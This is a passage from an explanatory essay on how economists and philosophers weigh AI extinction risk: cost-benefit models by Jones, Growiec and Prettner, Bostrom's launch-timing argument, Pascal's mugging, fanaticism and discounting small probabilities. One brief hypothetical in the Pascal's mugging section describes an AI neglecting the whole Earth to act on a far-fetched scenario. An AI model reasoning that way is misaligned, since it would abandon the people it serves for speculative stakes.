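This would not defeat the general case for spending, because Jones's baseline assumes that money does very little to reduce the risk. With American GDP at about $31 trillion, the baseline implies that the first $400 billion would lower the risk by roughly 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that the same sum would lower it by at least 0.1 points, more than 20 times as much, though their figure covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. The spending easily passes a cost-benefit test with their figure but fails with Jones's. Neither figure comes from data on how well safety measures work.

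A simpler test doesn't need the model. Jones's slides describe spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, as straightforward to justify. With each of 330 million American lives valued at $10 million, that sum is worth spending if it lowers everyone's chance of death by at least 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 33,000. On Jones's baseline, it would achieve a little over a third of that reduction. But a programme of the same cost that removed 3% of a 0.1% risk would roughly break even. A small risk that is easy to reduce can therefore justify more spending than a larger one that nobody knows how to reduce.

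### How much risk AI's benefits could justify

Cost-benefit analysis covers more than spending on safety. People could also delay building the most advanced AI, or not build it, but they would then lose any benefits it would have brought. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asks how large a chance of extinction those benefits could justify.

Suppose that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. In Jones's simplest model, people should keep using it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is 10 here. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. That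 value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra goods.

How fast the value of life rises depends on risk aversion, which economists write as γ. The higher γ is, the faster the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, however rich they are. People should then use the AI for 40 years, accepting a 1 in 3 chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk would be 5, which is below today's value of life, and they should never switch the AI on.

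Jones also works out the largest one-off risk worth taking for permanent benefits. The table gives the cut-offs for three kinds of benefit.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth makes little difference in the lower two rows because well-being has an upper limit when γ is above 1. Economists call such a utility function bounded. On Jones's scale for γ = 2, death counts as 0, an average American life today as 6, and a life of infinite consumption as 7. An AI that made everyone infinitely rich would therefore add 1 while putting at least 6 at risk. If people would otherwise stay at today's level, they should accept up to a 1 in 7 chance of death. But after Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth would give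 them about half of the gain anyway, so the limit falls to 1 in 14, or 7.1%.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk again because the ceiling doesn't apply to them. Jones supposes that AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With his discounting, the longer life is worth a third more than the current one even if nobody gets richer, which would justify a 25% risk. So a person with γ = 3 should refuse a 2% chance of extinction for wealth alone, but accept a 26% chance for the same wealth and a doubled lifespan. Anyone who uses this model to decide about AI needs to consider its effect on medicine at least as much as its effect on economic growth.

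Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, changes another assumption that favours taking the risk. In Jones's simplest model, the economy doesn't grow once people stop using AI. Houlden lets it grow by 2% a year, and in one case the best length of time to use AI falls from 37 years to 15.

### Where a threshold of 0.28% comes from

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a far stricter answer with similar tools. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans and takes over the main decisions in society. If its goals are wrong, everyone dies at once. If they are right, the economy grows by 30% a year, compared with 1.75% if there is no takeover. With a discount rate of 3% and risk aversion of 1.5, they find that people should develop such AI only if the chance of extinction is below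 0.28%. (One passage prints 0.0028%, but the paper's table and its discussion both give the higher figure.)

The threshold falls from about 45% when γ, the measure of risk aversion, is 1 to about 0.001% when γ is 2. Growiec and Prettner regard values above 1 as realistic because most studies of individual behavior suggest them. But they add that political leaders or the heads of AI companies may make the decision for everyone, and may be unusually willing to take risks.

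Risk aversion can't be the whole explanation, since Jones's cut-off at γ = 2 is 4.9%, several thousand times as high. The two papers also differ on the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. With γ = 2, Jones puts it at a seventh of present American consumption. Growiec and Prettner put it at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. At that level, people are already very close to the ceiling on well-being, so even 30% growth would add almost nothing to it.

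At their preferred risk aversion, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones uses 6, which he takes from the values that American policymakers use. If we put 6 into Growiec and Prettner's calculation and keep their growth and discount rates, the threshold rises from 0.28% to about 16%. People who cite 0.28% as the result of standard economics are therefore relying on a value of life about 70 times the usual one.

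The discount rate also matters. On the same assumptions, Growiec and Prettner find that AI would be worth developing even if it were certain to cause extinction, as long as extinction was at least 196 years away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date carries only about 0.28% of the total weight, which is why the two thresholds match.

They also calculate what people should pay if nobody can stop the technology. Even with γ = 1, which favours taking the gamble, people should permanently give up 87.5% of their consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In an economy growing by 30% a year, that would put their consumption only about seven years behind where it would otherwise have been. The figure is a poor guide to what a government could raise in taxes today, when growth is far lower.

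### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument from longer lives much further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette and prefers risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day as things are. Bostrom supposes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If it ended ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. Let p be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Launching it then raises life expectancy if

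(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97%.

This figure depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40, and many people wouldn't. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Someone who thought 1,400 years only twice as good as 40 should refuse any risk above 50%. In later versions Bostrom allows for diminishing returns to extra years but assumes mild risk aversion (0.26).

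The formula also compares launching now with never launching, although people could wait until the technology is safer. If superintelligence would have prevented all of the 170,000 deaths that occur each day, a year's delay would lose about 62 million lives, or roughly 0.75% of the people alive. Counted in lives, the delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points, which is impossible if the whole risk is 0.5%. If the risk is 20% and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, the delay saves more than twice as many lives as it loses. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, a year's delay loses a tenth as many lives.

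Bostrom's fuller models weigh these effects over time. For most of the values he tries, the best delay is short, usually less than ten years. Very fast or very slow safety progress favours an early launch, because the system soon becomes safe in the first case and waiting does little to reduce the risk in the second. The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate or the initial risk is very high. A discount rate of 3% also lengthens the delay if AI's only benefit is longer life, because most of the extra years are far off.

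He expects safety research to go fastest just after the most capable systems exist, when researchers can study them directly. For many settings, the best plan is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. But that burst of progress is one of his assumptions. Without it, hurrying through the earlier stage would give up time for safety work and gain little. The plan also needs people who have just built an immensely valuable system to be willing to leave it unused.

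Houlden's results for a six-month pause are mixed. In this version of Jones's model, AI brings 30% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, and the pause lowers that risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised the value of the future by up to 3.27%, but only when utility was less sharply curved and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. In the other cases, people lost more from postponing growth than they gained in safety.

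Using an average life expectancy hides people's conflicting interests. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than healthy, well-off people, who can wait longer. A single cut-off for everyone would expose many people to a risk they would have refused.

The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for speeding up AI and, in *Full speed ahead*, calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's claim is narrower, because the paper counts only the interests of people who already exist. In an online discussion of the paper, he told another critic that he would not call this the correct moral stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered. Someone who also cared about later generations would have much more to lose if the launch of superintelligence failed.

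### Pricing everyone's death at once

Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life by studying small risks, often around 1 in 10,000 a year, according to Shulman and Thornley. The package they propose lowers each American's chance of death by about 5.5 in 10,000 over a decade, or roughly 0.5 in 10,000 a year, which is within the range studied. Jones's opening calculation prices a 1% risk, which is 100 times the typical size.

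As a risk grows, people can't keep paying in proportion to avoid it. Hardly anyone could find $10 million to avoid certain death, and a family of four asked for $100,000 each would have to give up several years' income. Multiplying $10 million, a figure drawn from small risks, by a large risk therefore overstates what people would pay to remove it. Jones's model allows for some of this, since each further dollar given up hurts people more than the last. People asked to accept a large risk in return for benefits may demand far more than $10 million times the risk, and many would refuse any sum for certain death.

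Another question is whether it is worse for people to die together than separately. Jones treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. In *The A.I. Dilemma* he acknowledges that many people think otherwise, and that their view could lower the risk worth accepting. Growiec and Prettner suggest a reason for this view. A population can recover from ordinary deaths because the survivors can have children, but extinction leaves no survivors. They cite evolutionary research concluding that natural selection should make creatures more averse to a shared risk than to an equal risk that each faces separately.

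This is awkward for an argument that relies only on people now alive. If all that matters is each person's chance of survival, Jones's equivalence is correct and extinction is no worse than the same number of separate deaths. If extinction is worse, the difference must come from something else people value, such as their children's future or the survival of their culture. Cost-benefit analysis can include those things as long as living people would pay for them, and Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund measures for the long-term future on that basis. But the usual wage studies can't measure how much people would pay for them, because a miner who takes a dangerous job for higher wages expects his family and everyone else to outlive him if he is killed.

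## Whether very small chances of enormous losses should count

Cost-benefit analyses seldom count more than eight billion lives, because roughly that many people are alive today. Far more might live in the future, so some philosophers conclude that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than nearly anything else people could do with the same effort. Others distrust any method that gives so much weight to tiny probabilities. They would either ignore such probabilities or limit how much the outcomes can count.

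### Multiplying by the future

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He believed that most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He thought losing the last 1% was much worse, because the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

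Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), puts numbers on this. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for those billion years, and each of them lived for 100 years, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten quadrillion. Lowering the risk of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point, which is 1 in 100 million, would then save on average

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives

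or 100 million. If only people now alive counted, the same cut would save about 80.

Bostrom considers ten quadrillion lives a conservative figure because it leaves out settlements in space and minds that run on computers. Including both, he estimates 10⁵² lives. He suggests that anyone acting out of concern for humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

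The calculation assumes that two lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it doesn't matter when people live or whether they exist yet. Anyone who sees no loss in people never being born will reject it for that reason. People who accept the assumptions worry instead that the multiplication has no obvious stopping point. If 10 quadrillion lives are at stake, lowering the risk by 1 in 10 quadrillion counts as much as saving one person for certain. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, a reduction 10³⁶ times smaller would count as much.

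### Background risk

Humanity would have to survive many risks besides AI to reach ten quadrillion lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that Bostrom's calculation leaves out the risk of extinction in later centuries. If that risk stays at 20% a century, which is close to what several people who worry about existential risk estimate for this century, humanity can expect to survive only four centuries. If it stays at 1%, humanity can expect to survive 99.

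The table keeps Bostrom's billion lives a century and changes only the risk.

| Risk of extinction per century | Expected future lives | Lives saved by lowering this century's risk by 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| None after this century | 10 quadrillion | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1 trillion | 10,000 |
| 1% | 100 billion | 1,000 |
| 20% | 4 billion | 50 |

The last figure is even lower than the 80 lives saved among people now living, because Bostrom imagines a population only an eighth of today's. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting the full billion years, humanity must keep the risk below about 2 in a million per century, which is 100,000 times less than 20%.

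Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward*, draws an odd consequence from the simplest version of this model. Suppose people remove a fraction f of this century's risk, and each century is worth v. The gain is then

f × v

and the size of the risk drops out. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also shortens the future that people are trying to save. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 1% or 20%. If later centuries are better than earlier ones, a higher risk even makes the same fractional cut less valuable. People who argue for safety work by saying both that doom is likely and that the future is vast are therefore using two claims that pull against each other.

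Fewer people may also live in the future than Bostrom supposes. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which at most about 30 billion more people are ever born. Cutting the risk by 1 in 100 million would then save at most about 300 lives in expectation.

The main defense of the larger figures is that humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk falls to almost nothing for good. Thorstad thinks this is unlikely, but even a small chance of it would be enough. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people who survive this century will be safe for the next billion years, the expected number of future lives is at least ten trillion, and the 1 in 100 million cut is worth 100,000 lives. To get the expected number down to 100 billion, someone would have to put the chance of lasting safety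 below 1 in 100,000. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* rejects Thorstad's conclusion, and this seems a good reason to do so.

But with this reply, nearly all the value in the calculation comes from one scenario that may be very unlikely. Someone who relies on the reply needs to explain why other unlikely scenarios with enormous payoffs shouldn't count in the same way.

### Pascal's mugging

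The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, noticed that this kind of reasoning causes trouble even when the stakes are finite. In his *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people, a finite number far too large to write out, unless you hand over five dollars.

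The arrows are a way of writing enormous numbers. With two of them, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes. The number in the threat has four arrows. Writing out even the three-arrow number in ordinary digits would take more matter than the visible universe contains, yet anyone can describe the four-arrow number in a few characters.

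That shortness causes the problem. Yudkowsky was considering a formal version of Occam's razor, in which a hypothesis is less probable the longer its shortest description is. Adding an arrow makes the threat only slightly longer to describe, and so only slightly less probable, but it increases the number of victims enormously. An AI that reasoned strictly in this way would neglect the whole Earth to act on a far-fetched scenario. People dismiss the stranger's threat, but Yudkowsky could not say what principle justifies doing so and left the problem open.

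One natural reply is that paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, so the possibilities cancel out. But this works only if the two probabilities are exactly equal, because with so many lives at stake, even a tiny difference between them would determine whether to pay.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) tells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. When Pascal refuses, the mugger claims to have magic powers and offers him extra days of happy life instead. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger can and will deliver is 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion days, so Pascal's expected gain is 100 days, while the wallet is worth one happy day to him. Pascal values every extra day equally and has no aversion to risk. He can find no mistake in the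 calculation, so he hands over the wallet.

Before the mugger mentions magic, Pascal sensibly assigns lower probabilities to larger promises. He gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to a promise of ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower one to a promise of 2,000 times. If his credence always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, the mugger could never tempt him. The mugger then claims that he can deliver any amount, which makes a larger promise hardly less believable than a smaller one.

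Pascal could insist on the penalty anyway. But as Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) points out, someone who starts with a small enough credence in the stranger's powers must keep disbelieving in them even after the stranger snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. No realistic amount of evidence could make up for such a low starting point.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger from another dimension, who is easy to dismiss, with one who appeals to existential risk. In a pub, he hands a descendant of Pascal Bostrom's 2013 paper and tells him that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The only vaccine will come from a company that also brews beer, and it needs another £2 to keep its electricity on. Pascal's descendant gives the plague a chance of 1 in a billion and the story about the brewery 1 in a million, so the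 chance that both are true is 1 in a quadrillion. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, buying the mugger a pint saves ten lives on average.

Pascal then makes something like Thorstad's objection. He is 99% sure that humanity will die out early even if it escapes the plague, which cuts the value of the pint to a tenth of a life. The mugger replies that this is still a great deal for £2. At 20,000 days to a life, it comes to 2,000 days, though the dialogue prints 200. Background risk can reduce the pint's value further than Pascal realises. If the risk stays at 20% a century, the pint is worth only about two hours of life. If Pascal allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that later centuries will be safe, its value rises to about 200 days.

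Balfour's mugger leaves Pascal with a further problem, because Pascal can tell a similar story about anything. If he drives to one shop, he might crash into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The other shop uses bright orange packaging, which might one day irritate a head of state. Pascal wants to treat these risks as equal and choose the shop he prefers, but he has no reason to think they are exactly equal. If he always multiplies the size of a possible loss by its probability, he will have to spend his life comparing such risks.

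### Fifty thousand good trades

The stories might only show that people shouldn't trust strangers. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) removes the question of trust by assuming that all the probabilities are known.

Suppose you are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. This seems a good trade. He then keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of working by 0.999.

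| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. Someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night, having given up a 99% chance of ten billion years. But it is hard to say when the person should have stopped, since every trade looks as good as the first.

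There are only three ways to respond. The first is to say that at some point no increase in the payoff could make up for a slight drop in its probability, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. The second is to accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism, or what they call recklessness. The third is to deny that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first. Most philosophers are reluctant to give up that principle, and Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave this option aside.

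Fanaticism is just as hard to accept when other people's lives are at stake. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen compares a charity that saves one life for certain with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Many people would choose the second, which saves ten lives on average. A charity with a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people also saves ten on average, but giving to it means letting the one person die and almost certainly saving nobody.

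### Why some philosophers accept the gamble

Hayden Wilkinson accepts that a tiny chance of a large enough gain can be better than a certain but modest one. His *In defence of fanaticism* begins with a choice between spending $2,000 on bed nets, which will certainly save one person from malaria, and spending it on far-fetched research into computing with an exotic form of matter, which has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Wilkinson's intuition favours the bed nets, but he thinks intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

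His positive arguments don't assume that people should maximise expected value. One of them concerns distant events that nobody can affect, and Kosonen gives a version with small numbers. Suppose you can either create one happy life for certain or take a 10.9% chance of creating ten. Suppose also that a distant planet, which you can't influence, has a 10.9% chance of being empty and a 9.9% chance of holding each number of happy lives from one to nine, and that your gamble pays off if and only if the planet is empty. The table shows the chance of each total number of happy lives, counting both those you create and those on the planet.

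| Your choice | 1 life in total | Each total from 2 to 9 | 10 lives in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life for certain | 10.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| The gamble | 9.9% | 9.9% | 10.9% |

The gamble is better for the universe as a whole because it moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best and changes nothing else. If a distant planet shouldn't affect your choice, the gamble must also be better on its own. The same reasoning works with a million lives in place of ten and a chance of slightly over 1 in a million. It also works for any smaller probability if the prize is large enough, which leads to fanaticism.

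To avoid that conclusion, someone could say that the distant planet does matter. Wilkinson finds this absurd, because the right choice between two charities today might then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. This view can also lead people to choose the gamble while unsure about the planet, even though they know they would choose the certain life whatever they found there.

The arguments on this side have their own difficulties. One comes from the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 lives if this takes one toss, 4 if two, 8 if three, and so on. The expected number of lives is infinite, but every possible result is finite. Beckstead and Thomas observe that a person who maximises expected lives would therefore exchange any winnings for another round. They prove that every form of fanaticism leads either to this behaviour or to something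 even stranger.

Kosonen uses the same game to argue against the planet argument. The principle that distant uncertainty is irrelevant seems compelling when there are finitely many possible outcomes, but when there are infinitely many, it contradicts the equally compelling principle that moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones improves a gamble. Defenders of fanaticism therefore have to limit the first principle to cases with finitely many outcomes, which makes that principle seem less obviously true.

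Fanaticism also puts the pursuit of infinite value ahead of any finite good. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite reward beats any certain good, the same chance of an infinite reward must too. A person who reasons this way would neglect AI, pandemics and malaria as soon as someone described a possible route to infinite value. Bostrom's conclusion about existential risk would then follow only if reducing that risk were also the best way to pursue infinite value.

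### Treating small chances as zero

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defends this approach, which he calls Nicolausian discounting, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that someone who always maximises expected utility can needlessly end up poor and close to death after playing the St Petersburg game or paying a mugger who promises an enormous but very unlikely reward. Someone who discounts small probabilities would refuse to pay the mugger.

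The approach needs a threshold. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within the next day. He reasoned that such men don't worry about dying tomorrow, so nobody should worry about anything less likely. But 1 in 10,000 is also about an American's chance of dying in a road crash in a given year, and few people would call it foolish to guard against that.

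A lower threshold would avoid this result, but any sharp threshold causes problems for probabilities close to it. Beckstead and Thomas take 1 in 100,000 as an example. A chance just below that threshold of saving 10⁸⁰ lives is worth no more than a very slightly higher chance, just above it, of saving one. A chance of 1.1 in 100,000 still counts in full, so a big enough prize at those odds outweighs any certain good, and the threshold prevents fanaticism only about smaller probabilities. Making the threshold vague might soften the problem, since people don't agree exactly on which long shots are silly.

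Whether a probability falls below the threshold also depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. The expert panel's median chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2050 was 2%, which is 200 times Buffon's threshold. Spread evenly over the months until then, it is about 1 in 15,000 a month, which is below the threshold. Someone who considered each month separately would treat every monthly chance as zero and conclude that there is no risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that no version of the approach can avoid this dependence.

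Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version that avoids the simplest problem cases. It ranks all the possible results of a choice from worst to best and ignores only those at the extreme ends, where the total probability of a result at least that bad, or at least that good, is below the threshold. Dividing a catastrophe by the month in which it might happen no longer causes it to be ignored, because the equally bad results are ranked together and their probabilities are added. The problem with probabilities near the threshold remains.

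The problem can also return when many people take small risks separately. Suppose that 1,000 companies each release an AI system with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Using Buffon's threshold, each company would treat its own risk as zero, but together they would create a risk of about 1%. Applying the threshold to all the releases at once would solve this, but then someone has to decide which actions belong together. For example, fastening a seat belt might seem pointless if a driver counts only one trip, but essential if the driver counts a lifetime of trips or everyone's trips.

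Even the careful version doesn't protect Pascal from Balfour's mugger. Pascal gives humanity a 1% chance of surviving for the full billion years, whether or not he buys the pint. That chance is too large to ignore, so a tiny increase in it still counts, and the pint is worth a tenth of a life. To justify keeping his £2, Pascal would have to ignore unlikely differences between his options as well as unlikely results. But that rule also implies that hardly anyone in a large election should vote to affect the outcome.

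Discounting small probabilities might leave Bostrom's broader conclusion intact. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes Kosonen's argument that people can discount small probabilities, and so resist Pascal's mugger, while still caring about the far future. If the chance of extinction is a few per cent, and the chance of a long future is also well above the threshold for discounting, neither is small enough to ignore.

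### A ceiling on value

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to limit the payoffs instead of changing the probabilities. Suppose that no number of lives can be worth more than B times as much as one. Then a chance smaller than 1/B of saving any number of people is always worth less than saving one person for certain. If B is a trillion, a 1 in a quadrillion chance of saving any number of people is worth at most a thousandth of a life, which is too little to justify buying Balfour's mugger a beer.

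This approach reduces the influence of small probabilities gradually, whereas a threshold ignores every probability below it. Dividing the risk of a catastrophe into monthly risks also makes no difference, because the monthly chances still add up. However, someone has to choose B, and a trillion is no better justified than a billion.

A ceiling on value is easier to believe in for money than for lives. More money plausibly stops making a person much better off at some point, as Jones assumed in some of his calculations, but the trillionth person has as much to lose as the first. Utilitarians, who think saving twice as many people is twice as good, have to reject any ceiling.

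Beckstead and Thomas show that choices near the ceiling can be strange even when no tiny probabilities are involved. Suppose that ten billion years of happy life is almost as good as a life could be, and you must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives you ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A person with this ceiling may choose the first, giving up an even chance of vastly more happy life to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery.

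A ceiling on value also makes distant events matter. Beckstead and Thomas imagine historians in a utopia who are almost certain that people in the past lived very well too. If the historians are right, the world is already close to the ceiling, and improving everybody's life would add almost nothing. It could then be better to help just a few people, in a way that works only if a conspiracy has deceived the historians. A ceiling can therefore also lead people to choose actions that are very unlikely to help.

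For catastrophes, the limit has to apply to losses, which seems even less plausible than a limit on gains. Someone who thought ten billion deaths were already almost as bad as anything could be might prefer a 1% chance of a trillion deaths to a 1.01% chance of ten billion, risking a disaster 100 times as large to make disaster slightly less likely. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that badness has such a limit, since an extra year of suffering seems no less bad however many came before it.

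All of these responses are uncomfortable, but the choice among them makes little difference at ordinary probabilities. If the chance of catastrophe is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 and the calculation counts billions of lives, someone who ignores chances below 1 in a billion, or caps losses at a quadrillion lives, would make nearly the same decisions about AI over the coming century as someone who simply multiplies probability by loss.

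### Which AI estimates are small enough

People sometimes dismiss work on AI safety as a Pascal's mugging because they think the risk is only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, considers this a mistake. If nothing else changes, a risk ten times lower makes the work ten times less valuable, but it doesn't put it in a separate category that people can ignore.

Lewis points to precautions that everyone regards as sensible. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flying, so the chance of a failure on a typical flight is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Airliners have more than one engine and can land safely if one fails, so the chance of a fatal crash from engine failure is well below 1 in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failure and discuss it before every take-off. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to threaten humanity,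 even though the chance of a collision with one is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century. Lewis suggests 1 in a million as a cautious threshold above which people have no reason to worry about Pascal's mugging. Below that, the worry may or may not be justified.

Lewis's examples show that people don't round a 1 in a million risk down to zero, but not how much anyone should give up to avoid one. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes this objection to a similar argument by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. It accepts that wearing a seat belt or a helmet isn't fanatical, but denies that this makes arbitrary sacrifices at such odds reasonable. Fastening a seat belt takes almost no effort. It would be much harder to persuade a driver to give up a year of life for a 1 in a million chance of living ten million more. Lewis's threshold is best understood as the probability above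 which ordinary cost-benefit reasoning applies, and many expensive precautions will fail that test.

Lewis also recognises that whether a risk crosses the line depends on how people divide it up. Crossing a road without looking might carry a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million, but someone could make that as small as they liked by considering one step at a time. He therefore counts a risk as large enough if at least one reasonable way of grouping it gives 1 in a million or more.

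Yudkowsky, who coined the term, thinks people misapply it more badly than this. He meant it for payoffs so large that no reasonable penalty for complexity could offset them, which requires numbers like 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. Even the quintillion days that Bostrom's mugger offers are too few, because Yudkowsky is willing to give a stranger's claim to magic powers a probability below 1 in a quintillion. He complains that people now use the phrase whenever someone asks them for help with something very important, whether or not the probability is low. He rejects arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by huge stakes, including for existential risk, because he thinks anyone who looks should be able to find a danger with a more substantial chance of affecting the future.

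The table puts the main figures in order of size. The first five are estimates of the risk from AI.

| Figure | Size |
|---|---|
| Hubinger's chance that AI kills everyone within ten years | More than 1 in 10 |
| Expert panel's median for a global catastrophe from AI by 2050 | 1 in 50 |
| The same by 2030 | About 1 in 330 |
| The same by 2030, if AI progresses slowly | 1 in 1,250 |
| AI models' median for the next 12 months | 1 in 10,000 |
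| Lewis's line | 1 in a million |
| Cut in risk in Bostrom's calculation | 1 in 100 million |
| Chance that Balfour's pint saves humanity from the plague | 1 in a quadrillion |
| Chance that the devil's last ticket works | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

All five estimates are at least 100 times larger than Lewis's line, and the smallest covers only a year. Most of the figures are for a global catastrophe, which is more likely than extinction. But the panel's 1 in 50 would imply an extinction risk below 1 in a million only if fewer than 1 in 20,000 of those catastrophes killed everyone. Anyone who thinks these estimates are much too high can dispute them directly, without a theory about tiny probabilities.

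The proposals for reducing the risk are mostly above the line as well. Shulman and Thornley's reduction of 1 in 1,000 is far above it, and so is the reduction of 1 in 65,000 at which the AI portion of their package would pay for itself. Neither figure depends on how many people will live in the future.

The puzzle does affect claims that cutting the risk by 1 in 100 million or less should outweigh everything else because 10¹⁶ or 10⁵² people might one day live. It would also affect someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a billion and still wanted society to make large sacrifices for future generations. And it could matter to people who think catastrophe is very likely but see almost no chance of preventing it, since they are gambling on the small chance that their efforts succeed.

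## The view that the estimates are too unreliable for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that every published probability of extinction from AI is a guess. If they are right, there is little point in checking whether an estimate is above 1 in a million. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments shouldn't base decisions on these figures. They accept that one-off events can have probabilities, but they think nobody has given a good reason to believe the published estimates. They don't object to forecasting AI catastrophe as an academic exercise, and they think the results may help private companies.

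### Past cases, theory and judgment

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to similar events in the past. Car insurers do this with accident records. A different set of records might change the answer by 20% or so, which an insurer can tolerate. Tetlock thinks the method also works for events that look unique. No country had left the euro by 2015, but forecasters could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor say extinction from AI differs from such events only in degree, but they think the difference is enormous. People looking for a reference class have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and most of the uncertainty is about those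 two questions.

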